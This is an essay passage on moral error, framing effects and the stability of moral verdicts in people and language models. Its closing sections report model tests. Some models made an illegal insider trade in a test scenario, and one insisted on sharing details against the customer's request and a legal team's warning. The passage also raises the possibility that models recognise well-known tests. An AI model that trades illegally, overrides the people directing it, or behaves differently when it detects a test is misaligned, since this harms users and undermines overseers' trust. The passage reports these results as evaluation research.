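For a relativist, torturing prisoners for fun may be right by Caligula's standards and wrong by those of the society he governs, so the same list of verdicts can have a truth ratio of 1 by his standards and 0 by the society's. If the society's standards are the relevant ones, Caligula's verdicts are right only if they fit those standards, even if his own views are coherent. An outsider who has studied the society's standards carefully may then judge more reliably than a native who hasn't.

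### Expressivism and quasi-realism

On the standard version of expressivism, a non-cognitivist view, moral verdicts only express attitudes, such as Caligula's approval of torture, so neither his verdicts nor anyone else's have a truth ratio.

Simon Blackburn thinks that an expressivist can say more. As a quasi-realist, he starts from attitudes and tries to earn the right to talk of moral truth. A deflationary account of truth helps, because on that account saying that "stealing is wrong" is true is just another way of saying that stealing is wrong. A quasi-realist who disapproves of torture can therefore call Caligula's verdict false without adding "by my standards". Caligula's coherence makes no difference, because the quasi-realist can call him coherent without agreeing with him. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism*, quasi-realists differ from realists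 in denying that moral facts explain anything.

A quasi-realist who says that an ethicist is right nine times in ten is endorsing nine in ten of the ethicist's verdicts. Caligula would judge the same verdicts very differently. Whether a quasi-realist treats coherence as a good sign depends on which ways of forming attitudes she approves of.

Gibbard's expressivism treats judgements about what to do as plans, which allows for innocent mistakes. Kurth explains in *Expressivism and Innocent Mistakes* that someone's plan can make sense because it follows advice from a person they trusted, and still be incorrect because they chose a bad adviser. The dying woman's son could make this kind of mistake if he acts on what the language model told him.

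### Can a quasi-realist doubt her deepest convictions?

Blackburn offers an account of doubt in reply to the common suspicion that expressivism makes everyone infallible. On his account, a quasi-realist who says "I think eating meat is permissible, but I might be mistaken" is worrying that some improvement, such as better information, would lead her to abandon the belief. Egan, in *Quasi-realism and fundamental moral error*, grants that this account explains many of our concerns about moral error, but thinks it fails when the error is fundamental.

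A belief is entrenched if its holder would keep it through every change that they would count as an improvement. Caligula's approval of cruelty is entrenched. A quasi-realist can still call it mistaken, because she has her own view of what would improve him. But her own belief that cruelty is wrong may be entrenched too. On Blackburn's account, worrying that this belief is mistaken means worrying that some improvement would lead her to give it up, and no change that she regards as an improvement would do so. If her belief is entrenched, she therefore has to conclude that other people can be fundamentally wrong about morality but that she can't, and Caligula could use the same reasoning to reach that conclusion about himself.

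Blackburn answered in 2009 that quasi-realists have no such privilege. Egan's argument requires each of them to accept, without needing evidence, that whatever they believe in this entrenched way is true, and Blackburn denies that they must. The claim "if I can't be talked out of it, it's right" draws a moral conclusion from a fact about someone's mind, so a quasi-realist can treat it as a moral claim and reject it as conceited.

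This reply spares the quasi-realist from boasting, but it doesn't explain what she fears when she doubts an entrenched belief, if it isn't that an improvement would remove it. Ridge, in *I Might Be Fundamentally Mistaken*, thinks it unclear whether Blackburn's account can cover such cases, and notes that Egan takes it to be the only account available to a quasi-realist. If Egan is right about that, the account's failure would refute quasi-realism. James Lenman, in *Gibbardian Humility* (2014), is less troubled and argues that we can make the worry manageable by thinking about smugness as a vice and about the virtue opposed to it. That may well help a quasi-realist decide how to behave towards her critics. But if Egan is right, she still has to put her own rate of fundamental error at zero, even though she can estimate other people's.

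### Error theory

J. L. Mackie agreed with realists that moral judgements state beliefs, but thought those beliefs are false. On his view, someone who says "Caligula ought not to torture" claims that there is an objective demand on Caligula, whatever he wants, and no such demands exist. As evidence, Mackie pointed to the variety of moral outlooks and their apparent dependence on ways of life. He also argued that objective values would be very strange, since they would have to motivate people by their very nature, and it is hard to explain how we could know about them. Richard Joyce has defended a variant on which moral judgements are neither true nor false, because they presuppose something that doesn't exist.

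On Mackie's view, Caligula's verdict is false, and so is the verdict that he ought to release the prisoner. Anyone who gives only positive moral verdicts would therefore have a truth ratio of 0. Coherence wouldn't make these verdicts true or even indicate that they are, just as it doesn't for a consistent system of astrology.

People might still differ in how well justified their moral beliefs are. Machuca distinguishes forming a belief responsibly from forming it in a way that tracks the truth. An error theorist can allow that ordinary people hold moral beliefs responsibly if they have never encountered the evidence against moral facts, but she can't say the same about moral beliefs of her own. She can also prefer one adviser to another because he knows more about medicine or is kinder, but not because more of his positive moral verdicts are true.

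### How philosophers divide

*Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023) reports the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, which 1,785 philosophers answered. About 62% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% towards anti-realism. Among the subset asked a more detailed question, about 32% favoured naturalist realism, 27% non-naturalism (which includes robust realism), 21% constructivism, 11% expressivism and 5% error theory. No single account of moral error has majority support. Even a majority wouldn't settle the matter, because philosophers have no agreed list of right answers in metaethics either.

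### Which conclusions survive the dispute

Imagine a governor who is as coherent as Caligula but kind. Each of them gives a hundred verdicts about what they themselves ought to do with a prisoner. Caligula always says he ought to torture the prisoner, and the governor always says she ought to treat the prisoner humanely. The table shows their truth ratios under each view. The ratios rest on the assumptions that cruelty is wrong if realism is true, that the relativist uses the standards of a society that condemns cruelty, and that the quasi-realist condemns it too.

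| View | Caligula | The governor |
|---|---|---|
| Robust or naturalist realism | 0 | 1 |
| Street's constructivism | 1 | 1 |
| Korsgaard's constructivism | No such judge is possible | 1 |
| Relativism | 0 | 1 |
| Standard expressivism | None | None |
| Quasi-realism | 0 | 1 |
| Error theory | 0 | 0 |

Both judges would score perfectly on tests of stability and coherence. Of the views on which both judges can exist, only Street's implies that their truth ratios are correspondingly high.

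On any of these views, two contradictory verdicts can't both be true if the judge's values and the standards for assessing the verdicts have stayed the same. Factual mistakes also matter on every view. A doctor might lie to a patient because he wrongly thinks the patient would rather not know. If realism is true, his argument for lying has a false premise. If Street is right, he may have misread what his own values require. A quasi-realist can say that better information would change the doctor's mind, and an error theorist will at least agree that he is wrong about the patient.

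Even on Street's view, a verdict can be stable and still false, because someone can repeat it for decades even though it conflicts with their deeper values.

Other conclusions depend on the theory. If the doctor says that he may lie to the dying woman and the ethicist says that he may not, a realist can infer that one of them is mistaken. A follower of Street can infer this too, because both judgements are about the doctor's reasons, but would look to the doctor's values to find out which of them is mistaken. If the doctor and the ethicist were each asking what they themselves should do at the bedside, Street could allow that both are right.

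How the hospital should check an adviser's coherence would therefore depend on the view of moral truth. For a realist, coherence among the adviser's own verdicts is at most a sign that they are true. On Street's view, it shows little about whether the advice is right for someone else. A perfectly consistent language model could still give the son bad advice, because good advice for him would have to fit his own values.

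## What a change of verdict shows

When a judge gives opposite verdicts on the same question, a tester can count one error, as in Sinhababu's second method. It is less obvious what that count implies about the judge's other verdicts.

### The error bound

Suppose the ethicist gives a yes-or-no verdict on 100 cases. She sees each case in two versions that differ only in wording, and her verdict changes in 20 of the cases. The flip rate, d, is the share of cases in which a verdict changes between two morally equivalent versions, so here d is 20%.

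She has given 200 verdicts, in 100 pairs. Each of the 20 flipped pairs contains exactly one false verdict. In each of the other 80 pairs she gave the same verdict twice, so either both are true or both are false. The share of her verdicts that are false is therefore between 10% (20 of 200), if all 80 pairs are true, and 90% (180 of 200), if all 80 are false.

More generally, let w be the share of cases in which she is wrong both times. Her average error over the two versions is d/2 + w. Since w can be anything from 0 to 1 − d, the average error is at least d/2 and at most 1 − d/2.

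| Flip rate | Lowest possible error | Highest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 20% | 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 25% | 75% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

Andow (2016) points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing effects alone can't prove that moral intuitions are more often false than true. Even a judge who always changes verdict when a case is reframed is right exactly half the time, so the minimum error rate implied by changes of verdict never exceeds 50%. If the verdict never changes, the judge may be right every time or, like Caligula on a realist's view, wrong every time.

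The bound applies to the average error rate over both versions, and the rate on one version alone can be different. Suppose all of the ethicist's false verdicts came from the second wording. Her error rate was then 0% with the first wording and 20% with the second. A hospital that always used the first wording would get no false verdicts from her, but it couldn't learn this from the flip rate.

### What the bound assumes

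The derivation assumes that each question has one determinate answer. If there is no fact about whether this lie is permissible, neither of two opposite verdicts has to be false. On standard expressivism, no moral verdict is false. Sinnott-Armstrong suggests, in a passage that Demaree-Cotton cites, that people who reject moral truth can still call a process unacceptable if its verdicts flip. The upper limit also holds only if there are just two possible answers. If the ethicist can choose between "forbidden", "optional" and "required", two different verdicts may both be false, so the error rate can be as high as 100% whatever the flip rate.

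The change between versions must also be morally irrelevant. Some experimenters change the person who has to act from "Jim" to "you" and treat any difference in the verdicts as a framing effect. Demaree-Cotton disagrees, because people know far more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's, and these can affect what someone ought to do. If she is right, both verdicts could be true. People also disagree about who should decide that a difference is irrelevant.

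People also change their minds for good reasons. If the doctor approves of the lie on Monday, hears a convincing objection and condemns it on Friday, one of his verdicts is still false. But if the objection is sound, Monday's verdict was the false one, and the change is no reason to distrust what he thinks now.

### Bias and noise

A judge who answers on a scale can be wrong in two ways. Suppose the doctor rates how wrong the lie is from 0 to 100. He says 55 one day and 65 another, and the correct rating is 20. His average rating is 60, so his bias, the distance from his average to the truth, is 40. His noise, the typical distance from his ratings to their own average, is 5. Statisticians square these distances because the squares add up exactly:

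average squared error = bias² + noise²

The doctor's two errors are 35 and 45. Their squares average 1,625, which is the square of his bias (40) plus the square of his noise (5). If the correct rating were 60, his bias would be 0 and the average squared error would be 25. A tester can calculate the noise from his two answers alone, but needs to know the correct rating to calculate the bias.

The same split works for yes-or-no verdicts if a false verdict counts as an error of 1 and a true one as 0. Suppose the doctor approves of the lie on four days out of five, at random. His answers on two different days will conflict with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 32%. If the lie is permissible, he errs 20% of the time, with 4 percentage points from bias (0.2²) and 16 from noise. If the lie is wrong, he errs 80% of the time, with 64 points from bias (0.8²) and 16 from noise. The noise is half the flip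 rate in both cases, so when answers vary at random like this, the lower limit of the error bound equals the noise. The rest of the error, w, is the bias.

Repeating the question can remove noise but not bias. If the doctor answers every day for a year and adopts his most frequent verdict, he will almost certainly approve of the lie. He'll then be consistent, but still wrong if the lie is wrong. Rewording has the same limit when every version shares a distorting feature. If the dying woman's son always tells the story, comparing the versions won't expose his slant.

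### The argument from framing effects

A framing effect is a change of verdict caused only by morally irrelevant differences in wording or order. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) describes a well-known experiment by Tversky and Kahneman about a disease that is expected to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 people for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. When the descriptions mentioned lives saved, 72% of participants favoured the certain option. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first, and only 22% favoured that option.

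Sinnott-Armstrong uses results like this against intuitionism, the view that some moral beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs. His argument has five steps:

1. A moral intuition that arises under conditions which make it unreliable, when we ought to know this, is unjustified unless we can confirm it by inference from other beliefs.
2. Intuitions are unreliable wherever framing effects sway them.
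3. Framing effects sway moral intuitions in many situations.
4. We ought to be aware of this.
5. So in such situations a moral intuition is unjustified unless we can confirm it by inference.

Under this conclusion, the ethicist can be justified in her verdict if she can argue for it, but her argument may itself start from a moral intuition.

The second step needs more support, because a flip rate of 2% guarantees only that the average error rate is at least 1%. Sinnott-Armstrong gives 45% as a clear example of too high a chance of error. For framing effects alone to guarantee an average error rate that high, people would have to flip in 90% of cases. He can reasonably reply that nobody is entitled to assume that all their stable verdicts are true, so the likely error rate is higher than the guaranteed minimum. But estimating how often stable verdicts are false requires evidence other than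 the flips.

### How often does a frame decide the verdict?

Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step and tightens the second and third. In her version, an intuition is unreliable only if a frame is sufficiently likely to determine it, meaning that the person would have formed a contrary belief if only the frame had changed. Sinnott-Armstrong had called the probability of error large without estimating it. Demaree-Cotton looked for an estimate in published experiments.

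In one of these, by Haidt and Baron, Nick is selling a 1984 Mazda that has done 40,000 miles. A third of the Mazdas made that year break down at 50,000. Kathy asks which year had the defect, and Nick lies that it was 1983. Participants rated how immoral the lie was if the two were strangers, acquaintances or friends. Of those who read about the strangers first, 88% rated the lie as worse between friends than between strangers, compared with 66% of those who read about the friends first. From this 22-point gap, Demaree-Cotton concludes that a participant had a 22% chance of answering differently in the other order, and a 78% chance of giving the same answer.

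She repeated this calculation for thirty statistically significant effects of order and wording. On average, 80% of judgements would have stayed the same under the other frame, and the figures ranged from 60% to 96%. Only four of the thirty were under 70%, and she doubts those four. Three came from one study with just 25 people in each order, and the fourth came from changing "Jim" to "you".

She also suspects that experiments exaggerate the problem, because most use strange dilemmas about which people have no firm opinion. Many involve a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In several studies, the cases people had considered earlier affected their verdicts on whether someone may divert the trolley on to a track where it will kill one person, but not their verdicts on pushing a large man into its path. Shafer-Landau is confident that no change of wording would shake his belief that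 it is wrong to torture, humiliate and rape a child. This seems likely, but Demaree-Cotton concedes that researchers had not yet tested whether firm everyday convictions resist framing.

She considers the worry that several frames may act on someone at once. If three frames each had an independent 20% chance of determining a verdict, there would be a 49% chance that at least one did. She knew of no experiment that had examined how frames combine. She also could not say whether everyone is swayed a fifth of the time or a fifth of people are swayed every time. In the second case, a person who trusts their intuitions runs a 20% risk of being someone who is always swayed.

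### From "80% unaffected" to "80% reliable"

Demaree-Cotton finds that 80% of judgements would have been the same under a different framing, then asks whether "80% reliable" is good enough for justification and leans towards yes. But the share of verdicts that stay the same is not the share that are true. If 20% of verdicts flip, anywhere from 10% to 90% of verdicts could be true. For exactly 80% to be true, people would have to be right in 70 of every 80 cases where their verdict stays the same, and the framing experiments provide no evidence of that. Andow makes the same objection in a footnote, warning that people can give consistently incorrect answers.

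Demaree-Cotton's reply to Sinnott-Armstrong doesn't need this step. He has to show that framing makes moral intuitions too unreliable, and a flip rate of 20% is compatible with a truth ratio of 0.9. She distinguishes between ruling out a reason to doubt an intuition and giving a reason to believe it. Her data rule out a reason for doubt, at least if 20% is the right flip rate, but the hospital could not use them to find out whose intuitions are reliable.

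The two sides also disagree about how much error is acceptable. McDonald and colleagues, including Sinnott-Armstrong, think this depends on the stakes, since false moral judgements can break up families and societies. *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by some of the same people, disputes the philosopher Joshua May's estimates that framing affects only a minority of moral judgements, and only slightly. It also argues that framing would be a problem even if his estimates were correct.

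### Strength of conviction

A frame can also change how strongly someone holds a verdict without reversing it. Andow imagines John and Jane, who both think that it is wrong to claim benefits one isn't legally entitled to and that the state should support people with certain disabilities. John feels strongly about the first and weakly about the second, and Jane is the other way round. A yes-or-no survey would record the same answers from both, but they would probably design very different benefit systems.

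Andow therefore thinks that framing effects are a problem for moral philosophy even if Demaree-Cotton is right about how often they reverse a verdict. A student who always takes the climate justice class straight after the reproductive ethics class might find certain objections slightly weaker as a result, and choose a thesis topic accordingly. That choice could affect the student's career long after the effect on the intuition has faded.

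As evidence, he cites trolley experiments with answers on a six-point scale. In one case, reversing the order of the scenarios moved the average answer from 3.24 to 2.12, both on the same side of the midpoint. But Demaree-Cotton's table shows that the share of people on each side of the question differed by 28 percentage points between the two orders, so some of the movement in the average probably came from people switching sides, not just from a change in the strength of their views.

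A similar error bound applies to the strength of a judgement. If the doctor rates the lie at 30 out of 100 under one wording and 50 under the other, his two errors add up to at least 20 wherever the correct rating lies, so he is off by at least 10 on average. This assumes that there is a correct rating, which is a stronger assumption than that there is a correct yes or no.

As a remedy, Andow suggests that philosophers rely on which way an intuition points and ignore how strong it feels. He admits that this may be hard, because people may weigh their intuitions automatically, without noticing.

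### What comparisons between groups hide

Most framing experiments are between-subject, meaning that one group sees the first version and a different group sees the second. Nobody answers twice, so researchers can't observe anyone changing their verdict. They can measure only the difference between the groups, and people who would change their verdicts in opposite directions cancel out.

Suppose 70% of one group and 50% of the other approve of the doctor's lie. If the groups are otherwise alike, both columns below fit these results.

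| What people would say if they saw both versions | Fewest flips | Most flips |
|---|---|---|
| Approve in both | 50% | 20% |
| Approve only in the first | 20% | 50% |
| Approve only in the second | 0% | 30% |
| Approve in neither | 30% | 0% |
| **Flip rate** | **20%** | **80%** |

The difference of 20 points is therefore the lowest possible flip rate, and the highest is 80%. The average error must be at least 10% if the flip rate is 20%, and at least 40% if it is 80%. By the same arithmetic, the flip rate in the Mazda experiment could be anywhere from 22% to 46%. Demaree-Cotton's average of 80% unaffected is correct only if nobody flips against the general trend. McDonald and colleagues make a related criticism, that her inference obscures how much people differ in susceptibility.

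A change of wording sometimes moves people's verdicts in opposite directions. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich asked whether a traveller is morally obliged to shoot one captive to save the others. According to Demaree-Cotton's table, 19% of non-philosophers said yes when the traveller was "you" and 53% when he was "Jim". Among philosophers the figures were 36% and 9%. Someone who mixed the two groups in equal numbers would find 27.5% for "you" and 31% for "Jim", and might well report that the wording made almost no difference. Yet it would have changed the verdicts of at least 30% of the mixed group.

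The meta-analysis by McDonald and colleagues is the largest collection of evidence on valence framing, which describes the same outcomes as gains or losses. It combines 146 experiments from 109 articles, with 49,564 participants. Of these articles, 86 used between-subject designs, in which each person sees only one frame, and only 19 tested the same people under both. The average effect in the between-subject studies was 0.50 standard deviations, or 0.22 after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish striking results and leave out dull ones. If opinions follow a bell curve and people are split about evenly, an effect of 0.50 means roughly 60% approve under one frame and 40% under the other. An effect of 0.22 means about 54% and 46%.

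McDonald and colleagues conclude that intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests. The corrected effect seems too small to support this by itself, since a gap of 8 or 9 points is well below her average of 20. But she mostly studied the effects of order rather than of gain and loss framing, and neither figure includes flips that cancel out. They are more convincing when they argue that psychology can't show that moral judgements are reliable, but can show that they are unreliable to the extent that they are affected by factors everyone agrees are irrelevant. The error bound is also one-sided, because flips guarantee some error, but judgements that stay the same could all be wrong.

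### Asking the same people twice

Within-subject experiments give both versions to the same people, so researchers can count changed verdicts directly. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, argue that between-subject designs alone can't accurately estimate the extent of moral framing effects. They tested four types of framing effect within subjects and concluded that the results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgements. This is a weaker claim than saying that intuitions in general are unreliable.

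In these designs, people who recognise a question may repeat their earlier answer to look consistent, which hides flips. They may also answer differently for no reason connected with the frame. Such a flip still counts towards the error bound, but the wording shouldn't be blamed for it. It therefore helps to know how often people change their verdicts when nothing in the case has changed.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people in Britain and the United States six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated whether the agent should do it on a seven-point scale with "neither" in the middle. Six to eight days later, they rated the same dilemmas again, with new names for the characters so that fewer people would recognise the stories.

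The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66, where 1 would mean that the second set followed the first perfectly. Psychologists often treat 0.70 as adequate, though this is only a convention. About half of all ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint, changing from "should" to "should not" or the reverse. The share of these reversals ranged from 8% to 20% across dilemmas. Another 11% of ratings moved to or from the midpoint. If each dilemma has one right answer, at least 7% of the ratings in the two sets combined were false.

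Most of these changes do not seem to have come from careful thought. When 241 of the participants returned for a third round about a week later, their ratings correlated at 0.74 with those from the second round, and 12% of ratings crossed the midpoint. People who had reversed a verdict between the first two rounds were more likely to reverse it again, whereas a change made for good reasons should usually last. Only about 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds came from participants who said they had changed their mind after thinking or talking about a dilemma. This is weaker evidence than the repeated reversals, because people don't always know why they changed their answer.

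The reversals were spread across many people. Over six dilemmas, 46% of people reversed no verdict, 33% reversed one, and most of the rest reversed two or three. This bears on Demaree-Cotton's question about whether a few people produce all the reversals, although here they came from the passage of time rather than a change in framing. Some may also have come from inattention, since people who answer an online survey for a dollar might take more care over a real decision.

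Moral verdicts can reverse depending on whether people judge acts separately or together. *Moral preference reversals* reports six studies with 719 people in total. When participants judged the acts separately, they rated killing one person directly to save many as worse than killing one person indirectly to save a few. When they compared the two acts side by side, the ranking reversed, including when the same people did both tasks. The two rankings contradict each other, so at least one is false. Seeing the acts together may make people notice how many lives are at stake, which would make the joint ranking the better one, but the reversal itself is not evidence of this.

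### Do philosophers resist order effects?

In 2012, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether professional philosophers have steadier moral intuitions than other people, as an intuitionist might argue in reply. They gave some participants pairs of familiar dilemmas, such as trolley cases, in one order and gave others the same pairs in the opposite order. The philosophers' judgements shifted with the order at least as much as those of the comparison groups.

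In one study, researchers asked participants whether an act was morally equivalent to an omission in a pair of scenarios about a vest. According to figures Demaree-Cotton collected, 44% of non-academics judged them equivalent when the act came first and 33% when the omission came first. Among participants with a PhD in ethics, the figures were 38% and 17%. In a similar pair about oxygen, however, the order had no statistically significant effect on the ethicists. When asked whether actively killing one person to save others is worse than letting one die, 56% of the ethicists said yes in both orders. But different people saw each order, so the order could still have changed individual verdicts in opposite directions that cancelled out.

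A follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), found no sign that order effects were smaller among philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issues tested, or among those who claimed expertise on them. Expertise did not seem to reduce the effects of wording either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman limit their conclusion to the types of scenario they used, so it may not extend to a clinical ethicist's judgement about a patient she has met.

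The results count against the claim that training protects philosophers from order effects. They don't show that philosophers' verdicts are true no more often than other people's. If the ethicist and the dying woman's son both change their verdicts with the order in 20% of cases, the ethicist could still be right 90% of the time and the son 10%, or the other way round.

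## How stable language models' moral verdicts are

If a tester starts a fresh conversation each time, a language model can't see its earlier answers and so can't match them. Asking the same question a hundred times this way shows how much the model's verdict varies when the prompt stays the same. The tester can then check whether rewording the question makes the verdict vary more.

### How to build a stability test

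The tester writes several morally equivalent versions of a case. For the deathbed lie, one version might open with the woman's question and another with her son's request. The tester then gives the model each version many times and calculates the verdict rate, such as the share of runs in which the model permits the lie.

Suppose 60% of a model's answers permit a particular lie, however the question is worded. A tester who tried two wordings once each would get opposite answers 48% of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4) and might wrongly attribute the difference to the wording. With 100 runs of each wording, the rates would typically fall within about 5 points of 60%. A difference between 57% and 63% could easily arise by chance, but one between 30% and 90% would be strong evidence that the wording matters.

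In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, the researchers separate the two sources of variation by subtracting the variance that random sampling would produce:

variance due to wording = variance of the verdict rates − p(1 − p)/n

Here p is the average verdict rate, n is the number of runs per version, and a negative result counts as zero. Suppose five versions have rates of 90%, 80%, 60%, 40% and 30%. Their average is 60% and their variance is 0.065. With 100 runs each, sampling accounts for 0.0024 of this variance and wording for the other 0.0626, so a change of wording typically moves the rate about 25 percentage points from its average.

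To get a stability score, the researchers divide the variance due to wording by 0.30, the largest variance that five rates can have, then take the square root and subtract the result from 1. The score in this example is 0.54. A score of 1 would mean that wording made no difference.

MoralChoice (2023) gave 28 models moral choices of high and low ambiguity, and measured how uncertain their answers were and how much they depended on the question's wording. *SaGE* (2024), by Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, asked 11 models roughly 50,000 questions made by paraphrasing 10,000 originals. A model summarised each answer as a rule of thumb, and the researchers scored how close in meaning the rules for paraphrases of the same question were. No model scored above 0.681 out of 1, and GPT-4 scored lower than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the score measures how similar a model's principles are, and answers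 based on similar principles can still reach opposite verdicts.

### Four conditions for a coherent policy

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* argues that a model can't follow any set of values unless its choices form a coherent policy, a consistent way of getting from situations to choices. The paper proposes four conditions for such a policy.

The first is verdict stability, which the score above measures. The second, monotonicity, concerns changes that do matter morally. If the harm at stake rises step by step, the model may change its choice at some point, but it shouldn't switch back and forth. The monotonicity score is the net change in the verdict rate divided by its total movement, with an allowance for noise. If the rate goes from 20% to 40%, 60%, 50% and then 70%, the net change is 50 points and the total movement is 70, so the score is about 0.71 before the allowance.

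The third condition is decisiveness, which measures how far the model's verdicts are from a coin flip. The fourth, Pareto viability, requires the model to choose an option when everyone affected prefers it and every relevant authority permits it. If the model does so in a share c of such cases, it scores 2c − 1, so guessing scores 0. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four scores, so a zero on any condition makes it zero.

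The researchers tested nine models in three simulated jobs, each requiring a choice between two actions. In the first, the model monitors an industrial plant and can stop a chemical leak, but has instructions to wait for approval. In the second, it decides whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, it can either answer a customer's question about a financial company's use of personal data or send the customer a link to the privacy policy.

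Each scenario had five paraphrases at each of five levels of escalation, such as larger leaks or higher prices, and each of the 25 combinations was run 100 times. Versions with extra information that resolved the dilemma one way or the other were also run, 20 times for each combination. Each model completed 10,500 runs in total, at a temperature of 0.7.

| Model | Lowest scenario score | Highest scenario score | Largest shift from rewording (points) |
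|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 88 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.35 | 0.98 | 55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 99 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 73 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 46 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 86 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.21 | 0.99 | 77 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.19 | 0.89 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 97 |

The 99-point shift means Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always took an action under one wording and almost never under another, at the same level of escalation. If that case had one right answer, about half of the model's choices across the two wordings were wrong. This was the model's worst result among the fifteen sets of paraphrases, so it isn't typical. But a hospital that tested only one wording couldn't tell whether it had found one of the bad cases.

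A good score in one scenario didn't predict a good score in another. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the leak and 0.21 on the privacy question. Most models did well on monotonicity, and only five of the 27 model-scenario combinations scored below 0.9. Decisiveness was a more common weakness, and on the privacy question six of the nine models scored below 0.20.

A low decisiveness score doesn't always mean that a model answers at random, because the researchers average over the paraphrases before they calculate it. A model that always acts under three wordings and never under the other two has an average rate of 60% and a decisiveness of 0.04, even though its behaviour under each wording is predictable. Its stability score would be 0, so readers have to consider the two scores together.

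The researchers offer two explanations for the instability. A model may have an underlying policy that the wording partly hides, in which case a tester could estimate the policy by averaging over many paraphrases. Or the model may have no policy beyond its responses to particular wordings. An average would then only describe a mixture of different responses, and the model's truth ratio would depend on which wordings its users chose.

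### Are the conditions neutral between moral theories?

The researchers say that testers can apply their conditions without choosing a moral theory, and describe Pareto viability as their only moral commitment. The other three conditions are less neutral than this suggests.

Stability comes closest to a test that doesn't depend on disputed moral views, because hardly anyone thinks that a company's name or the label on an option matters morally. A full paraphrase is riskier because it can change what a reader notices, and people may disagree about whether that change is morally relevant, as they do about changing "Jim" to "you".

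Monotonicity rules out some defensible policies. An engineer might close a valve without permission when a leak is tiny, because little can go wrong, or when it threatens a school, but wait for permission when the leak is moderate. The engineer would lose marks because the decision changes and then changes back when only the size of the leak varies.

Decisiveness is harder to defend as a general requirement. Suppose two patients have equal claims to the last ventilator, and a doctor tosses a fair coin because she thinks each deserves an equal chance. Over many such cases she favours the first patient half the time, so her decisiveness and overall score are both 0. The researchers object to low decisiveness because it means treating indistinguishable cases in opposite ways, but a fair lottery also does this.

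They could reply that the doctor is decisive about holding a lottery. That seems right, but a test would detect this only if tossing a coin were one of the options, and their scenarios offer just two actions. A model's random choice also differs from a lottery if the model then gives reasons for it as if the chosen option were better. None of the three scenarios involves two people with equal claims, so the objection counts more against the general condition than against these particular results.

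The researchers designed the scenarios so that both actions would be morally defensible. Someone who thinks both are permissible can choose one today and the other tomorrow without making a mistake. Random choices in such cases make a model hard to predict, but they don't by themselves show that any of its moral verdicts is false.

Pareto viability conflicts with strict moral rules. Suppose the dying woman has said she would prefer a comforting lie, her family agrees and the hospital permits it. A doctor who believes lying is always wrong will still tell her the truth. If the test also includes an equal number of cases in which everyone wants the truth, he will make the approved choice half the time. His Pareto viability score is then 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0, which makes his overall score 0 too, even though he applies the same rule in every case.

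Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a similar result on the privacy question, scoring a perfect 1 for decisiveness but only 0.43 for Pareto viability. It sometimes insisted on giving the customer details even after the customer had asked to read the policy online and the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained errors. Sticking to principle looks like a mistake here, but the score would have been just as low if the principle had been a good one.

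### Temperature and company names

*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* also reports a second experiment, which ran a published scenario in which a model can trade on inside information 300 times at each of eleven temperatures from 0 to 1. DeepSeek V3.1 made the illegal trade in 5.3% of runs at temperature 0 and 53.3% at 0.6. Qwen3 235B went from 1.7% at temperature 0 to about 30% at 0.7 and above. Mistral Small 3.2 made the trade in 59% to 76% of runs, slightly less often at higher temperatures. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B almost never made it at any temperature.

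In theory, DeepSeek's rate at temperature 0 should have been either 0% or 100%. But repeated batches of 300 runs differed by 3 to 10 points, and lowering the temperature didn't reduce this variation. So even a hospital that sets the temperature to 0 should run a question more than once.

At a temperature of 0.7, they also changed details such as the names of the company and the manager. Llama 3.3 70B never made the trade with some company names, but with other details it did so in up to 88.7% of runs. The three models that had refused at every temperature also refused in all 27,000 of these altered runs. These models may have a firm disposition against insider trading, or they may have learned to recognise a well-known test. If they recognised the test, their stability here is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar dilemma.

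### Everyday disputes

In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) tested four models on everyday conflicts. They used 2,939 posts from r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models had to assign fault to the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or answer that it was unclear.

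Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rewrote the posts. Surface edits, such as adding that the weather was unusually warm, changed 7.5% of verdicts, while edits to what the researchers call the point of view changed 24.3%. Two people checked 100 of the rewritten posts and agreed that all preserved the central conflict.

To find out how much of this was random, van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each original post three times. The three verdicts didn't all match on 3.9% of posts for GPT-4.1, the lowest share, and 13.4% for DeepSeek V3, the highest. The researchers conclude that the effect of surface changes is mostly noise. However, their comparison overstates the noise, because they ran each changed post only once. A model that departs from its usual verdict in 2% of runs will give mismatched verdicts in about 6% of sets of three. The surface changes therefore probably had a small effect of their own.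 GPT-4.1 changed 7.3% of its verdicts after them, well above even the inflated 3.9%.

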